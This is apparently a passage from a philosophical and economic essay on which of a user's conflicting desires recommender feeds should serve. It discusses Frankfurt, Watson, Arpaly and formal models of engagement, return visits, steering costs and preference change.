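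Sen used the device mainly to describe moral views, though he thought it could also express an ideology or a set of political priorities. A person can rank her possible preferences by how moral they are, by how well she would live if she had them, or by how much her friends would admire them, and these rankings may differ. Sen did not claim that the highest-ranked preferences measure welfare. In *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, Silva-Leander (2011) formalised part of Sen's critique to look for a non-utilitarian standard for assessing welfare.

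### Watson's objection and Frankfurt's reply

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asked why a desire should gain authority by being about another desire. On Frankfurt's account, our user's volition settles which of her two first-order desires is more truly her own. Watson replied that the volition is just another desire in the conflict. She might not care about the volition, which would make her a wanton with respect to her second-order desires. A third-order desire could back the volition, but the same question would arise about that desire, and so on endlessly.

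Frankfurt anticipated this objection in 1971, writing that nothing except common sense and "a saving fatigue" keeps people from forming desires of ever higher orders. But he thought a person could stop non-arbitrarily by identifying decisively with one of her desires. Her commitment then "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no question about them open. Watson thought this reply was either lame or an admission that commitment matters and the orders of desire don't, since a person can commit herself directly to a course of action, such as going to sleep. Usually, he added, people first ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and only afterwards form desires about their desires, for the same reasons.

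Watson's own theory rests on a distinction between valuing and desiring that he traced to Plato. (Economists draw a different distinction when they model a person as an impulsive self and a patient one.) To value something is to judge it good, and that judgement carries some motivation, but a desire can arise without any such judgement. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet and see nothing good in doing so. More often, a person sees some good in what she wants, but her desire is out of proportion to that good. On Watson's view, she is a free agent to the extent that her judgements about what to do determine what she does.

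Watson thought that appetite can be part of why people value something. People value eating partly because they get hungry and enjoy food, and most would feel they had lost something if capsules fed them instead. In the same way, our user can value an hour of silly videos because she is in the mood for them. A value differs from a mere desire in its source, so nobody can tell the two apart just by looking at what she wants. For example, she may want to watch the next video because her sister made it, or only because it has started.

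Even the user may find it hard to know which it is. Watson pointed out that wanting something can make people think it worthwhile, but only while they want it. That may be why the user thinks at midnight that one more would be worth it. People can also mistake the effects of their upbringing for judgement. Someone who learned as a child that divorce is wicked may still recoil from it when he no longer sees any reason to stay married. The user's guilt about her phone could come from her upbringing in the same way. Watson's test is what a person would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, makes for a "good, fulfilling, and defensible life". The test helps, but a defensible life may be morally decent and still go badly for the person who lives it, so the test doesn't measure welfare either.

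Watson later weakened his own theory. In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987) he conceded that a person can throw herself wholeheartedly into something she doesn't judge best, because it is fun or thrilling. It would be odd to say that she is not herself at such moments, and some late evenings with a phone must be like this. *Frankfurt II*, a set of lecture notes on the debate, raises a different difficulty. The philosopher David Lewis held that to value something is to desire to desire it. If Lewis was right, Watson's values are second-order desires, and the question Watson asked about Frankfurt's second-order desires applies to them too.

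Frankfurt returned to the problem in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), comparing it to checking arithmetic. Someone who adds up a column of figures could keep checking the answer indefinitely, but it isn't arbitrary for her to stop once she is confident that further checking would give the same result. He argued that a commitment to a desire is likewise decisive when a person makes it without reservation, believing that no further accurate inquiry would change her mind.

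This is a good answer to the charge that any stopping point is arbitrary, but it is less useful to someone who has to rank videos. Sums have correct answers, and people who check theirs are usually right, so their confidence is some evidence that they are right. Frankfurt gives no comparable reason to think that wholehearted people are right about how to live. Critics of recommenders also worry mostly about cases in which the user has reservations. Our user set a limit at four and overrode it at midnight, so she seems never to have made the decisive commitment that would settle which desire is hers.

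### Emily quits chemistry

Frankfurt and Watson gave priority to the desires or judgements that a person endorses. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly has described people whose considered judgement is worse than the impulse that goes against it. In *On Acting Rationally Against One's Best Judgment* (2000), she gives the example of Emily, who has always believed that she should take a doctorate in chemistry. Once in the programme, Emily grows restless and sad. The research doesn't use her talents, and the people who thrive there are nothing like her. She registers these facts but ignores them when she deliberates. One day she quits on an impulse, calls herself lazy and irrational, and feels a relief that she can't explain. She doesn't see until years later that she had good reasons to leave and that her feelings had been responding to them all along.

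Arpaly's other well-known case, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), is Huckleberry Finn. Huck believes that he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and despises himself when he can't bring himself to do it. Arpaly thinks Huck acts well, because he has come to see Jim as a person, although he can't put this into words.

A user can be like Emily. An accountant, for example, might say in every survey that he wants long articles about the economy, but spend his evenings watching videos about repairing clocks, which he calls procrastination. If he is unhappy as an accountant and would be content as a clockmaker, a feed based on his survey answers will hide his best evidence of this.

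Emily does endorse her decision in the end, so a defender of reflection can answer that her reflective preference was right once she had formed it properly. But that later preference can't guide her at the time, when her only considered view is that she should stay. The answer also doesn't cover Huck, who never changes his mind about what he ought to have done. Nor do Arpaly's cases show that impulses are generally wise. She chose them because the impulse responds to good reasons, and plenty of people quit things simply because they are hard. To distinguish these people from Emily, an observer must look at how the programme was affecting each of them, which requires some idea of what a good working life is like.

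### Twelve seconds of video

Brown applies Frankfurt's distinction to social media feeds. He thinks feeds make it harder for people to act on the desires they endorse but can help them understand themselves. He takes authenticity to include both.

He imagines scrolling past one video and stopping at the next for twelve seconds. The system will probably show him more like it. Yet there are several things that might have happened:

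- He enjoys such videos and would like more of them.
- The video caught his eye, and he has no view about which kind he would rather want.
- It caught his eye, but he thinks such videos a waste of time and would rather see more like the one he skipped.
- It caught his eye, but he thinks both kinds a waste of time and would rather see something else.
- He wasn't watching, because his spouse was talking to him.
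- He hated it, watched for that reason, and wants no more.

Brown reproduces a simplified scoring formula from Thorburn and colleagues:

score = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

P stands for probability. Viewing time gets the same weight whichever of the six descriptions is true, and none of the seven terms represents what the user would like to want. The penalty for clickbait comes closest, since most people regret clicking on it, but it applies equally to the few who don't.

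Only some of the six descriptions involve a second-order desire in Frankfurt's sense. Wanting different videos is a first-order desire, and thinking some videos are a waste of time is closer to what Watson calls valuing. Brown calls whatever a person endorses on reflection "second-order", so his argument is about reflective preferences of either order.

Brown concludes that feeds frustrate users' reflective preferences "by design", because they depend on signals from which nobody can infer those preferences. The ambiguity of the signals doesn't establish this on its own. If a twelve-second view were simply uninformative about what users endorse, the feed would sometimes match their reflective preferences and sometimes miss them. It would frustrate them systematically only if it favoured what catches the eye over what people endorse. This is plausible, and Brown supports it with work on online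 manipulation and an experiment in which many people chose to limit their own screen time. How far the two diverge is an empirical question, which other experimenters have studied by asking people for their ideal preferences. Months of data also remove some of the ambiguity. Interruptions by a spouse average out, and a user who watches videos because she hates them may leave angry comments. But if two users enjoy these videos and come back every night, no amount of viewing data can show that one of them wishes she didn't enjoy them.

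Brown takes an example from Nick Schuster and Seth Lazar's *Attention, Moral Skill, and Algorithmic Recommendation* (2024). A person may find it hard to resist headlines about what some star of the 1990s looks like now. Schuster and Lazar write that she may also have a higher-order preference not to be drawn to them, if she cares about being productive, getting accurate information and limiting her screen time. Somebody who cares about none of these things has no such preference, but a further complaint of theirs would still apply to her. They regard attention as a moral skill, the ability to notice what matters morally, and they argue that feeds as now designed can weaken it. A user who wholeheartedly wants celebrity gossip could get exactly what she endorses and still attend badly by this standard. The complaint may be sound, but it rests on a view about what people ought to attend to,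 regardless of what they want.

Brown sees some value in behavioural signals when he discusses self-understanding. He cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who came to realise that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify recommended a playlist described as "sapphic". A survey of her reflective preferences would have missed this, since she hadn't yet formed the relevant one. Like Emily's restlessness, her behaviour seems to have responded to something missing from her view of herself.

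The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who let an algorithm tell them what they feel have given up responsibility for making up their own minds. Brown replies that House treated the recommendations as raising a question, which she then answered for herself. He worries more that recommendations can mislead users about themselves. In his example, Farah considers herself a progressive Muslim but notices that her feed is full of posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like one, and sees less of her family. But the system may have picked the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. Brown therefore wants recommenders to give users reasons for their recommendations, and in particular to explain what "people like you" means.

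He also wants to give users more control, and admits that the two aims can conflict. If House had received only the music she asked for, she would never have seen the playlist. As one remedy, he suggests that the app point out the pattern and ask whether she would like more. People can be wrong about themselves, and their behaviour may help them find out. That is a reason, unrelated to selling advertisements, to let behaviour count. But it assumes that it is good for people to understand themselves. Most of us would agree, but an operator who acts on this reason for the user's sake has still judged what is good for her.

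### Asking for values

If neither clicks nor second thoughts are always reliable, perhaps a system should ask people about something other than their preferences. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose "thick models of value", which are structured descriptions of what people care about and why. They argue that a preference ordering mixes values with impulse, addiction and social pressure, with no way to separate them. For example, someone who puts her career before her relationships has the same ordering whether she is ambitious or giving in to other people's expectations.

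Like McQuillin and Sugden, they object that correcting preferences for bias or missing information relies on value judgements from outside, and they extend the objection to second-order preferences. They also argue, on practical grounds, that a researcher has to select a few of the infinitely many comparisons he could ask a person to make. To find out whether she values integrity, he might ask whether she would break a promise under pressure, but he would think of that question only if he already knew what integrity is.

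Their alternative is to take a stance on the form of values while leaving the content open, much as a grammar constrains how sentences are built but not what people say with them. Their example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method developed by Oliver Klingefjord, one of the paper's authors, and his collaborators. A language model interviews people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A participant might first say that ChatGPT should tell her not to have one, because of what the Bible says. When asked what he would pay attention to in choosing a good response, he may mention whether she can talk to mentors with more life experience. The method records such criteria as values if they are not merely means to something else. Participants then judge whether a person who moves from one value to another in that situation becomes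 wiser, and an algorithm uses their judgements to find the values that the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win.

An engineer could learn more about our user from such an interview than from her wish for fewer videos. If asked what she notices when an evening on the app goes well, she might say that she ends up with something to tell her sister. This answer is specific enough to act on, and it would explain why the three clips from her sister bothered her less than the other seven.

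However, the restriction on form excludes some content. Edelman and colleagues want to distinguish values from tastes as well as from addictions and fleeting fads, and much of what people want from a video app is a matter of taste. Few people would want an operator to ignore their fondness for slapstick because it isn't part of what makes a life good. The method also filters out slogans, and a believer who thinks that obedience to scripture comes first might object that the interview had replaced her conviction with something milder. Although the participants decide what is wiser, the designers chose to ask them about wisdom. The 89% were judging a procedure for a chatbot's replies, which differs from judging a feed they would use every evening. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that they are taking a stance, and they list the lack of existing implementations among the approach's problems.

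### Can the user settle it?

An operator who distrusts all these attempts to find the authoritative desire might count every desire equally, but would then have to say in what respect they are equal. Our user wants another video, wants to sleep, and wants her desire for sleep to win. If each desire counts once, she should put the phone down, by two to one. If each counts according to its strength, as measured by her actions, the next video wins. If each counts according to how long it lasts, sleep probably wins again. The three desires don't determine how to add them up. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would also object that equal counting treats her verdict on her own desires as just one more desire to count.

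The operator needs a different kind of reason to favour her reflective desires. If Watson is right, the reason can't be that they are of a higher order, and Emily's case makes it hard to claim that they are always wiser. He could argue that reflection usually leads people to better choices, or that people are entitled to govern themselves by the standards they endorse. These are respectable arguments, but they rest on claims about welfare and autonomy that he can't derive from her desires alone.

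The best reply is that our user can supply the reason herself. The operator can ask her which of her desires should count and follow her answer, as a friend might agree to hide her cigarettes. He must accept that a person has the authority to decide which of her desires others should serve, but he needs no opinion on whether two videos are better for her than ten. Someone who thinks that people's choices show what they want better than their statements do would reject this principle, but it is far less contentious than any theory of welfare. For a user who asks the app to stop her after two videos and never regrets it, this policy seems right to me, and it is hard to see whom it could wrong.

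Letting the user decide which of her desires should count works less well when she changes her answer. If she sets a limit at four in the afternoon and overrides it at midnight, both are instructions about which desires should count, and the principle gives no way to choose between them. The operator could make any change to the limit take effect the next day. Many users would probably welcome this, but it favors the afternoon choice over the midnight one, and the operator still has to choose the length of the delay.

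Her answer may also have been shaped by someone else. In his introduction to the anthology, Watson asks whether the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them from birth, might still have second-order volitions that work perfectly well. He admits that his own theory faces the same problem. A milder version could occur on an app. After a month of videos about discipline and early rising, a user may sincerely ask for less entertainment, and an operator who complies will be following a wish that his own feed helped produce.

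Users who don't say what they want are the most awkward case. Brown cites Stray and colleagues' observation that many people see no value in using platforms' controls, so passive use remains the default. He points out that this applies to existing controls, such as a button for seeing fewer posts of some kind, and that people might say more to a recommender they could talk to. Even so, the app has to show something to new users before they have said anything, and to people who never will. Ranking by viewing time until they speak up serves whatever they want while they are watching, while ranking by what other people say they endorse serves a reflective preference that these users may not have.

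## Formal models of users torn between short-term and long-term desires

An operator who ranks by viewing time until users speak up assumes that people who watch longer usually get more of what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model to find out when this holds. They assume a platform that wants only to make its users happy and ignores advertising revenue. It can observe how long users stay but not how much they benefit. In the model, even this platform can make its users worse off.

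### Chips, salad and two selves

Kleinberg and his co-authors start with the example of a party host who sees that a guest has eaten most of a bowl of potato chips and wonders whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or he may be hoping that someone will move the bowl out of his reach. If the bowl had held salad, the host could have refilled it without this doubt. How much a guest eats is therefore a good guide to what he wants with some foods but a poor one with others.

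To represent such a guest, they divide a person into two decision-makers, as economists who study self-control often do. The impulsive self, which they call "system 1", reacts only to the item in front of it. The forward-looking self, "system 2", compares staying with whatever else the person could be doing, and knows that the impulsive self may keep her there longer than planned. Four numbers describe a session on a video app:

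- *p* is the chance that a video appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave.
- *q* is the chance, after each video, that the forward-looking self still wants more.
- *v* is the average value of a video to the forward-looking self while it still wants more.
- *W* is the value of the time a video takes, if she spent it on something else.

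Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content, after the British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

A session has two parts. In the first, the user still wants to watch. This part lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average, for the same reason that someone who rolls a die until a six comes up needs six rolls on average. Each video brings her v − W. In the second part she has had enough, but she stays for as long as the impulsive self keeps going on to the next video. This part lasts p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each one costs her W, because she gets nothing from it and could have been asleep. Adding up the two parts gives:

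expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The forward-looking self decides whether to open the app. If the first formula gives a negative number, she stays away, and her utility and session length are both zero.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, so she wants ten videos on average. The table shows the effect of making the videos more moreish while changing nothing else about them.

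| p | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 10/11 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | She stays away | – | 0 | 0 |

An engineer who tested the first three versions by session length would choose the third, which leaves the user no better off than if she had never opened the app. If he then made the videos slightly more moreish, she would quit, so he would see engagement rise with every change until it collapsed. Kleinberg and colleagues think this explains why heavy users sometimes suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

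### What session lengths leave out

Engagement can also rise because the videos have become better. Suppose the company starts again from the first row, leaves p at zero and raises q to 13/14, so that the videos hold her interest for longer. The average session again lasts 14 videos, but her utility is now 14 instead of 6. The engineer can't tell from the average session length which change he has made.

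A full record of every session would not solve the problem either, because swapping the values of p and q in this model does not change the distribution of session lengths. If v = 3 and W = 1, a user with q = 0.9 and p = 0.8 wants ten videos, watches four more, and ends up with a utility of 16. A user with q = 0.8 and p = 0.9 wants five, watches nine more, and ends up with a utility of 1. Sessions average 14 videos in both cases. With more data of this kind, the engineer could estimate the two values more precisely but still could not tell which was p and which was q.

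Moreish content isn't always bad for the user, because people may also enjoy what keeps them watching. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a case where v rises along with p. If v rises from 2 by the same amount as p, and W and q are as in the table, the user's utility climbs from 10 to about 14.7 when p reaches 0.68. It then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.95 and the average session is nearly 30 videos long. So an engineer who increases engagement helps her at first and harms her later, and can't tell from session lengths where the change occurs.

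They also prove that engagement can be misleading for a second reason, unrelated to impulse. The most engaging content may hold people's interest for longer but give them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have done. For example, with p at zero and W at 1, a user gets a utility of 10 from five videos worth 3 each, but only 5 from ten videos worth 1.5 each. But if none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility. Ranking by engagement is therefore reasonable for some collections of content, which they compare to salad.

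To find out which kind it has, a company needs evidence from outside the session. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several sources:

- It can survey users after their sessions. If satisfaction rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.
- It can count how many people come at all. Longer sessions combined with fewer visitors are a bad sign.
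- It can insert a break into the feed. People who still want to watch will carry on, while those who were only hooked have a chance to leave.
- It can switch on autoplay and see what gains most. If viewing of celebrity gossip rises much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

These tests are sensible, and a company could run most of them cheaply. Each depends on an assumption about how to interpret the evidence, as Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge in discussing design changes such as autoplay. A user who leaves at a break may have been hooked until then, or the break may have spoiled her enjoyment.

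The model also bears on Sugden's view that people are better served by having more options. In an extended version, the user picks her next video from several thumbnails, any of which may tempt her impulsive self. If each independently has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of five does is 67%. A longer menu gives her forward-looking self better videos to choose from, but makes it less likely that this self gets to choose. The menu that maximises engagement is often longer than the one that is best for her, though Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case where it is shorter. Sugden would answer that a user who taps on a thumbnail is using her opportunity, whichever "self" tapped.

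### Whose utility the formula measures

So far, "utility" has meant utility to the forward-looking self. Kleinberg and colleagues grant that a person could be described as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they explicitly treat those of the forward-looking self as her "actual" preferences and the impulsive ones as an obstacle. This is an evaluative choice among conflicting preferences, which they don't derive from the mathematics or from data about users. The conclusion that longer sessions can be bad for a user depends on this choice.

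They do give the impulsive self a utility of its own for each video. It determines whether the user goes on to the next one, but it doesn't count towards her welfare. To see how much depends on leaving it out, suppose that each extra video gives her some pleasure after all, worth k on the scale that values her time at 1. In the second row of the table she watches four extra videos, so her total becomes 6 + 4k. In the third row she watches ten, and it becomes 10k. (Both sums leave out any impulsive pleasure from the first ten videos, which would favour the more moreish versions further.)

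If k is 0.5, the totals for the three versions are 10, 8 and 5, so the least moreish one is still the best. If k is 1.5, the totals are 10, 12 and 15, and the order is reversed. Whether quitting is good for her also depends on k. When p is 0.95, the forward-looking self stays away and avoids what it counts as a loss, but if k is 1.5, she misses an evening that would have been good for her on balance.

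Few people would set k as high as 1.5 for the last videos of a long night, and some would say that compulsive watching isn't pleasant at all. But viewing data can't determine k, and leaving the impulsive self out of the sum sets it to zero. A company could ask users how much they enjoyed the extra videos, but it would still have to decide how to weigh that enjoyment against the lost sleep, and the two selves would disagree about that.

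The best defence of the stipulation is that many users would make it themselves. Researchers have documented self-control problems with social media, so p is probably above zero for many people, and those who complain about their own scrolling usually side with the self that wanted to stop. That would justify the stipulation for them, but not for someone who regards an occasional late night as one of the pleasures of life. The forward-looking self also lacks the authority that Frankfurt claimed for a person's second-order volitions, because its preferences are ordinary first-order ones about videos and time. A user could have a very effective forward-looking self and still wish she were more spontaneous.

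### Ranking only where choices agree

Economists can also decline to choose between the selves. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) developed a rule on which one option beats another only if a person never chooses the second when the first is available. Fumagalli borrows this rule in his defence of the preference theory. Bernheim and Rangel start with choices and make no claim about the "true" preferences behind them. The person must never choose the second option over the first under any "ancillary condition", which is roughly what Lecouteux and Mitrouchev call context. The time at which a person chooses is one such condition.

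The rule never ranks options in a circle, with x better than y, y better than z, and z better than x, however erratic the person's choices are. If the person would pick an option from a set under at least one condition that counts, the rule also never ranks another option in that set as better. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other rule with this second property makes fewer comparisons than theirs.

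The rule can settle some questions about a feed. If a user never picks a video with broken sound when she could have the same one with good sound, fixing the sound makes her better off, and we need no theory of the self to say so. But the rule can't rank our user's two videos against her ten, so an app that holds her to two and an app that gives her ten both pass. It also can't settle many of the choices between ranking by viewing time and ranking by next-morning surveys, because these set what she picks in one condition against what she picks in another. A recommender has to put some video first, so a rule that leaves such options unranked is little help.

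Bernheim and Rangel explain why we can't remove the conflict by treating ten videos chosen at midnight as a different good from ten videos chosen at four. A planner who has to give someone a red car or a green one can ask which she would choose, because the colour is the same whoever chooses. But if "chosen by her" were part of what defined the good, her choices couldn't guide the planner, since any car he picked would no longer be chosen by her. A recommender that selects the next video is in the same position. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger differently, as a state that properly affects what is good for a person, and tiredness seems similar. But our user may know at four that she will be tired at midnight and still prefer two videos for that hour, in which case the conflict remains.

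They allow an economist to get more verdicts by "pruning", which means excluding some choices as poor guides to welfare, such as those made while confused. When a person's choice changes with time, they give arguments for trusting either the earlier or the later one. The earlier choice may be the better guide because the person makes it at a distance from temptation. The later one may be better because people properly appreciate a reward only in the moment and think about it too intellectually beforehand. "Choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy," they write. They don't object to settling it on other grounds, but they want economists to state and justify the judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues meet the first half of this demand by stating their judgement plainly.

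### "As judged by themselves"

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein propose a standard meant to give more guidance while still deferring to the person. They say their policies should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Their best-known example is a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is most prominent on the counter. The director can't just give customers what they would have chosen anyway, because their choices depend on where she puts the food. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she should arrange it for the customers' benefit. A feed raises the same problem, since some item has to come first and people tend to choose that item.

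The example is a strong argument that whoever arranges the options can't avoid influencing the choice. It is less clear what "as judged by themselves" means for people whose judgement changes with the arrangement. Thaler and Sunstein come closest to an answer when they describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made if they had paid full attention and had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

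Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that correcting preferences in this way assumes a rational agent hidden inside each person, an objection Fumagalli tries to answer. On this view, a psychological shell around the agent causes the mistakes, and the economist must work out what the agent would have chosen. Economists assume the agent is rational without trying to describe its psychology.

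In a field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later, from a menu that included apples and Mars bars. For the same delivery time, people were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack if they ordered in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than if they ordered just after lunch. Being hungry today is a poor reason to want a Mars bar next week, so the choices look inconsistent. But the inconsistency doesn't show which choice was the mistake, because even a worker with full attention and unlimited intelligence, who knew everything about both snacks, might want either.

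Infante and his co-authors accept that some choices can reasonably be called mistakes. For example, energy suppliers sell an identical product at different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Everyone would rather pay less for the same thing, so prices rank the tariffs objectively. There is no such ranking for choosing between an apple and a Mars bar, or between watching two videos and watching ten.

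The standard of "complete self-control" implies that the user should stick to her limit only if we assume that wanting more at midnight is a lapse. If she had set the limit in a passing fit of guilt, ignoring it might have been the better decision.

The forward-looking self in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues resembles the inner agent that Infante and colleagues criticise. It has stable preferences, correctly estimates what a visit will be worth, and has no psychology of its own. Kleinberg and colleagues offer the two selves as a simplification, and their warning about session data still holds, because it requires only that people watch some videos for reasons other than wanting them. The criticism applies more strongly to their claim to measure the user's utility, because if no single self has the authority to judge what a visit was worth, the formula measures that utility from one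 chosen point of view.

A company could drop the inner agent and ask the actual person, for example in a survey the next morning. But her answer would depend on the context in which she was asked. Infante and colleagues cite evidence that people judging how satisfied they are with their lives give too much weight to whatever they happen to be thinking about. A user who has just struggled out of bed will be thinking about sleep, so she may give it too much weight in her answer.

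A later paper, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends correcting people's preferences without assuming an inner agent. Its argument relies on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of procedural rationality (how she reasons). This may well answer the complaint about psychology, since an economist can ask whether preferences are coherent without imagining an inner agent who holds the coherent ones. It helps less with deciding which preferences to keep, because a user who always wants two videos and one who always wants ten are both coherent.

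### Return visits as evidence

Perhaps a company can look at a different kind of behaviour instead of consulting any inner self. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), who work at Meta, propose to infer utility from whether people come back. They reason that a session which only gratified an impulse may draw a user back for a short while, but that people keep returning in the long run to something useful to them.

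They describe visits with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a time. Seismologists can use such models for aftershocks. The rate at which a user opens the app at time t is:

rate(t) = μ + the sum over past visits of [α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

Here μ is the rate at which she would come anyway, and s is the time since a given visit. The first term in the brackets is the pull of impulse and the second is the pull of utility. Each α is the average number of further visits that one visit directly triggers, which depends on how well the videos matched her impulsive or her considered tastes. Each β sets how fast the pull fades. The crucial assumption is that β₁ is larger than β₂, so impulse fades faster. In the main simulation, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. After one unit of time, the pull of impulse has dropped to about 2% of its initial strength,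 while the pull of utility is still at 37%.

Agarwal and his co-authors prove that, under certain conditions, a long enough record of visits determines both sets of tastes. The app can then rank videos by the considered tastes alone. In simulations, this ranking achieved the highest utility possible in their setup. Ranking by a mixture of both tastes achieved about half as much once the two conflicted even slightly.

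The simulated user behaves exactly as the model assumes, so these simulations test the model's arithmetic but not whether real people behave that way. The method also needs a lot of data. One experiment used 1,024 sequences of 1,000 visits each for a single user, which would take a person who opened an app 50 times a day about 56 years to produce. A company could pool the records of similar users, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest. One of their conditions is that what the app shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before, and a feed that learns from her behaviour would probably not meet it.

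The assumption about fading matters most for the user's good. When Agarwal and colleagues made both pulls fade at the same rate, their method could no longer separate the two kinds of taste. Habits can cause this problem because they may bring people back for years. If our user opens the app in bed every night out of habit, its pull will fade slowly and the method will record it as utility. The method can also miss utility, since a video that teaches someone to fix a dripping tap may be the most useful thing she sees all month and still give her no reason to return.

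Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addictive behaviour and that people may keep returning to an app that fails to serve their goals. They cite evidence that utility and long-term retention tend to go together, and expect return visits to be a better guide than engagement on average. That seems likely because, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out when they suggest counting visitors, people usually have more chance to think before opening an app than between two videos. But labelling the slow-fading pull "utility" still depends on a view about which of a user's motives reflect her good. They also warn against simply maximising the number of daily users, because a platform could do this by making each session compulsive enough to bring people back the next day.

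### What it costs to steer the algorithm

If a company can't reliably tell whether it is serving a user's forward-looking self or her impulsive one, a determined user might try to teach it. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates the burden this would place on her. The platform in this model, unlike the well-meaning one, only maximises engagement. The user's forward-looking self decides whether to accept each recommendation, and her impulsive self decides how long she stays. The algorithm learns from what she accepts and adjusts what it offers.

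In one example, a woman wants calm music while she works. She is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her, and she listens for longer once they start. A music app designed to increase listening time will therefore tend to play the singer. To change what the app plays, she has to refuse the singer's songs when they come up, even though she would have got some enjoyment from them.

Say that a calm recommendation is worth 5 to her while she is working and one by the singer is worth 4. If she accepts the singer every time, she gets 4 from each recommendation. If she refuses the first and the app then switches to calm music, she gets nothing once and 5 each time after that. Over T recommendations she gets 4T by accepting and 5(T − 1) by refusing, so refusing pays only if she looks more than five recommendations ahead. In general, the horizon she needs is:

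r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

where r(b) is the value to her of the better item and r(a) the value of the more tempting one. Shirali calls this minimum horizon the burden of alignment. If she is less far-sighted than that, she goes on accepting the singer, the app goes on playing him, and she has in effect adapted to the algorithm's objective. The burden also depends on other people. The formula applies when most listeners' behaviour pushes the app towards the singer. If enough listeners share her aims, the app offers calm music without this sacrifice.

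When the singer is worth 4.5 to her, the required horizon doubles to ten recommendations, and when he is worth only 1, it drops to 1.25. So steering takes the most patience when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one. These are also the cases in which she loses least per song by giving in, though small losses add up over a year of working days.

Shirali then adds a button that signals lack of interest and takes the user a little effort to press. Instead of having to refuse songs to show what she wants, she can press the button and still listen to the singer some of the time. If her calm sessions last half as long as those with the singer and pressing the button lowers her payoff by 0.1, the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.1. The button works because the effort of pressing it makes a press credible evidence of what she wants.

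The result gives qualified support for simple user controls. Shirali assumes that the user knows how much she values each kind of music and that the algorithm can infer her strategy from past data. The values of 5 and 4 also come from her forward-looking self, so the question of whose utility counts arises here too. But he does not treat her aim at work as a lasting preference. On a free evening she may want to hear the singer for hours, and he would then model her as a different type of user.

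The company decides how much effort the button takes. If the effort is 1.5 instead of 0.1, perhaps because the button is three menus deep, the horizon the listener needs rises from 3.1 to 4.5, nearly what it was without a button. Where the company puts the button therefore affects how patient she must be to get the calm music she wants while she works, even if the company has no opinion about the singer.

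## Models of recommenders that change users' preferences

In Shirali's model, the listener's tastes stay the same however often she hears the singer. But people often come to like a song because they keep hearing it, and the same may happen with news, videos and opinions. If a feed changes what a user wants, "satisfy her preferences" doesn't specify whether the operator should go by the preferences she had before the change or the ones she has afterwards.

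### A calm feed and an angry feed

In an invented example, a woman reads the news on an app. On a scale from 0 to 10, she values a week of calm news at 6 and a week of angry news at 4. A calm feed leaves these preferences unchanged, but after a week of an angry feed she values calm news at 3 and angry news at 9.

The calm feed scores 6 to the angry feed's 4 when both are judged by the user's initial preferences, but the angry feed scores 9 to the calm feed's 6 when each is judged by the preferences it produces. Even an operator who is neutral about content and consults only her preferences has to choose between these comparisons, and so decide which of her preferences count. He has to do this even if her preferences at any one time don't conflict, and she does what she says she wants to do and endorses it on reflection.

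The 9 comes from the woman after the change and the 6 from the woman who never changed, so comparing them also assumes that a point means the same to both. It does if a point stands for a click, but then the numbers measure how much she reads, not how good the reading is for her.

### Why a system can gain by changing its users

Some companies train recommenders with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones bring the highest total reward over time. For a feed, the reward is usually some form of engagement.

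Suppose our reader's ratings are also the number of stories she reads each week. In her first week on the angry feed she still has her old tastes, so she reads four stories. After that she reads nine a week. Over T weeks she reads 6T stories on the calm feed and 4 + 9(T − 1) on the angry feed. The calm feed leads 6 to 4 after one week, but the angry feed leads 13 to 12 after two weeks and 85 to 60 after ten. A system that maximizes the number of stories she reads over two or more weeks will therefore choose the angry feed, even if no engineer intended to change her tastes.

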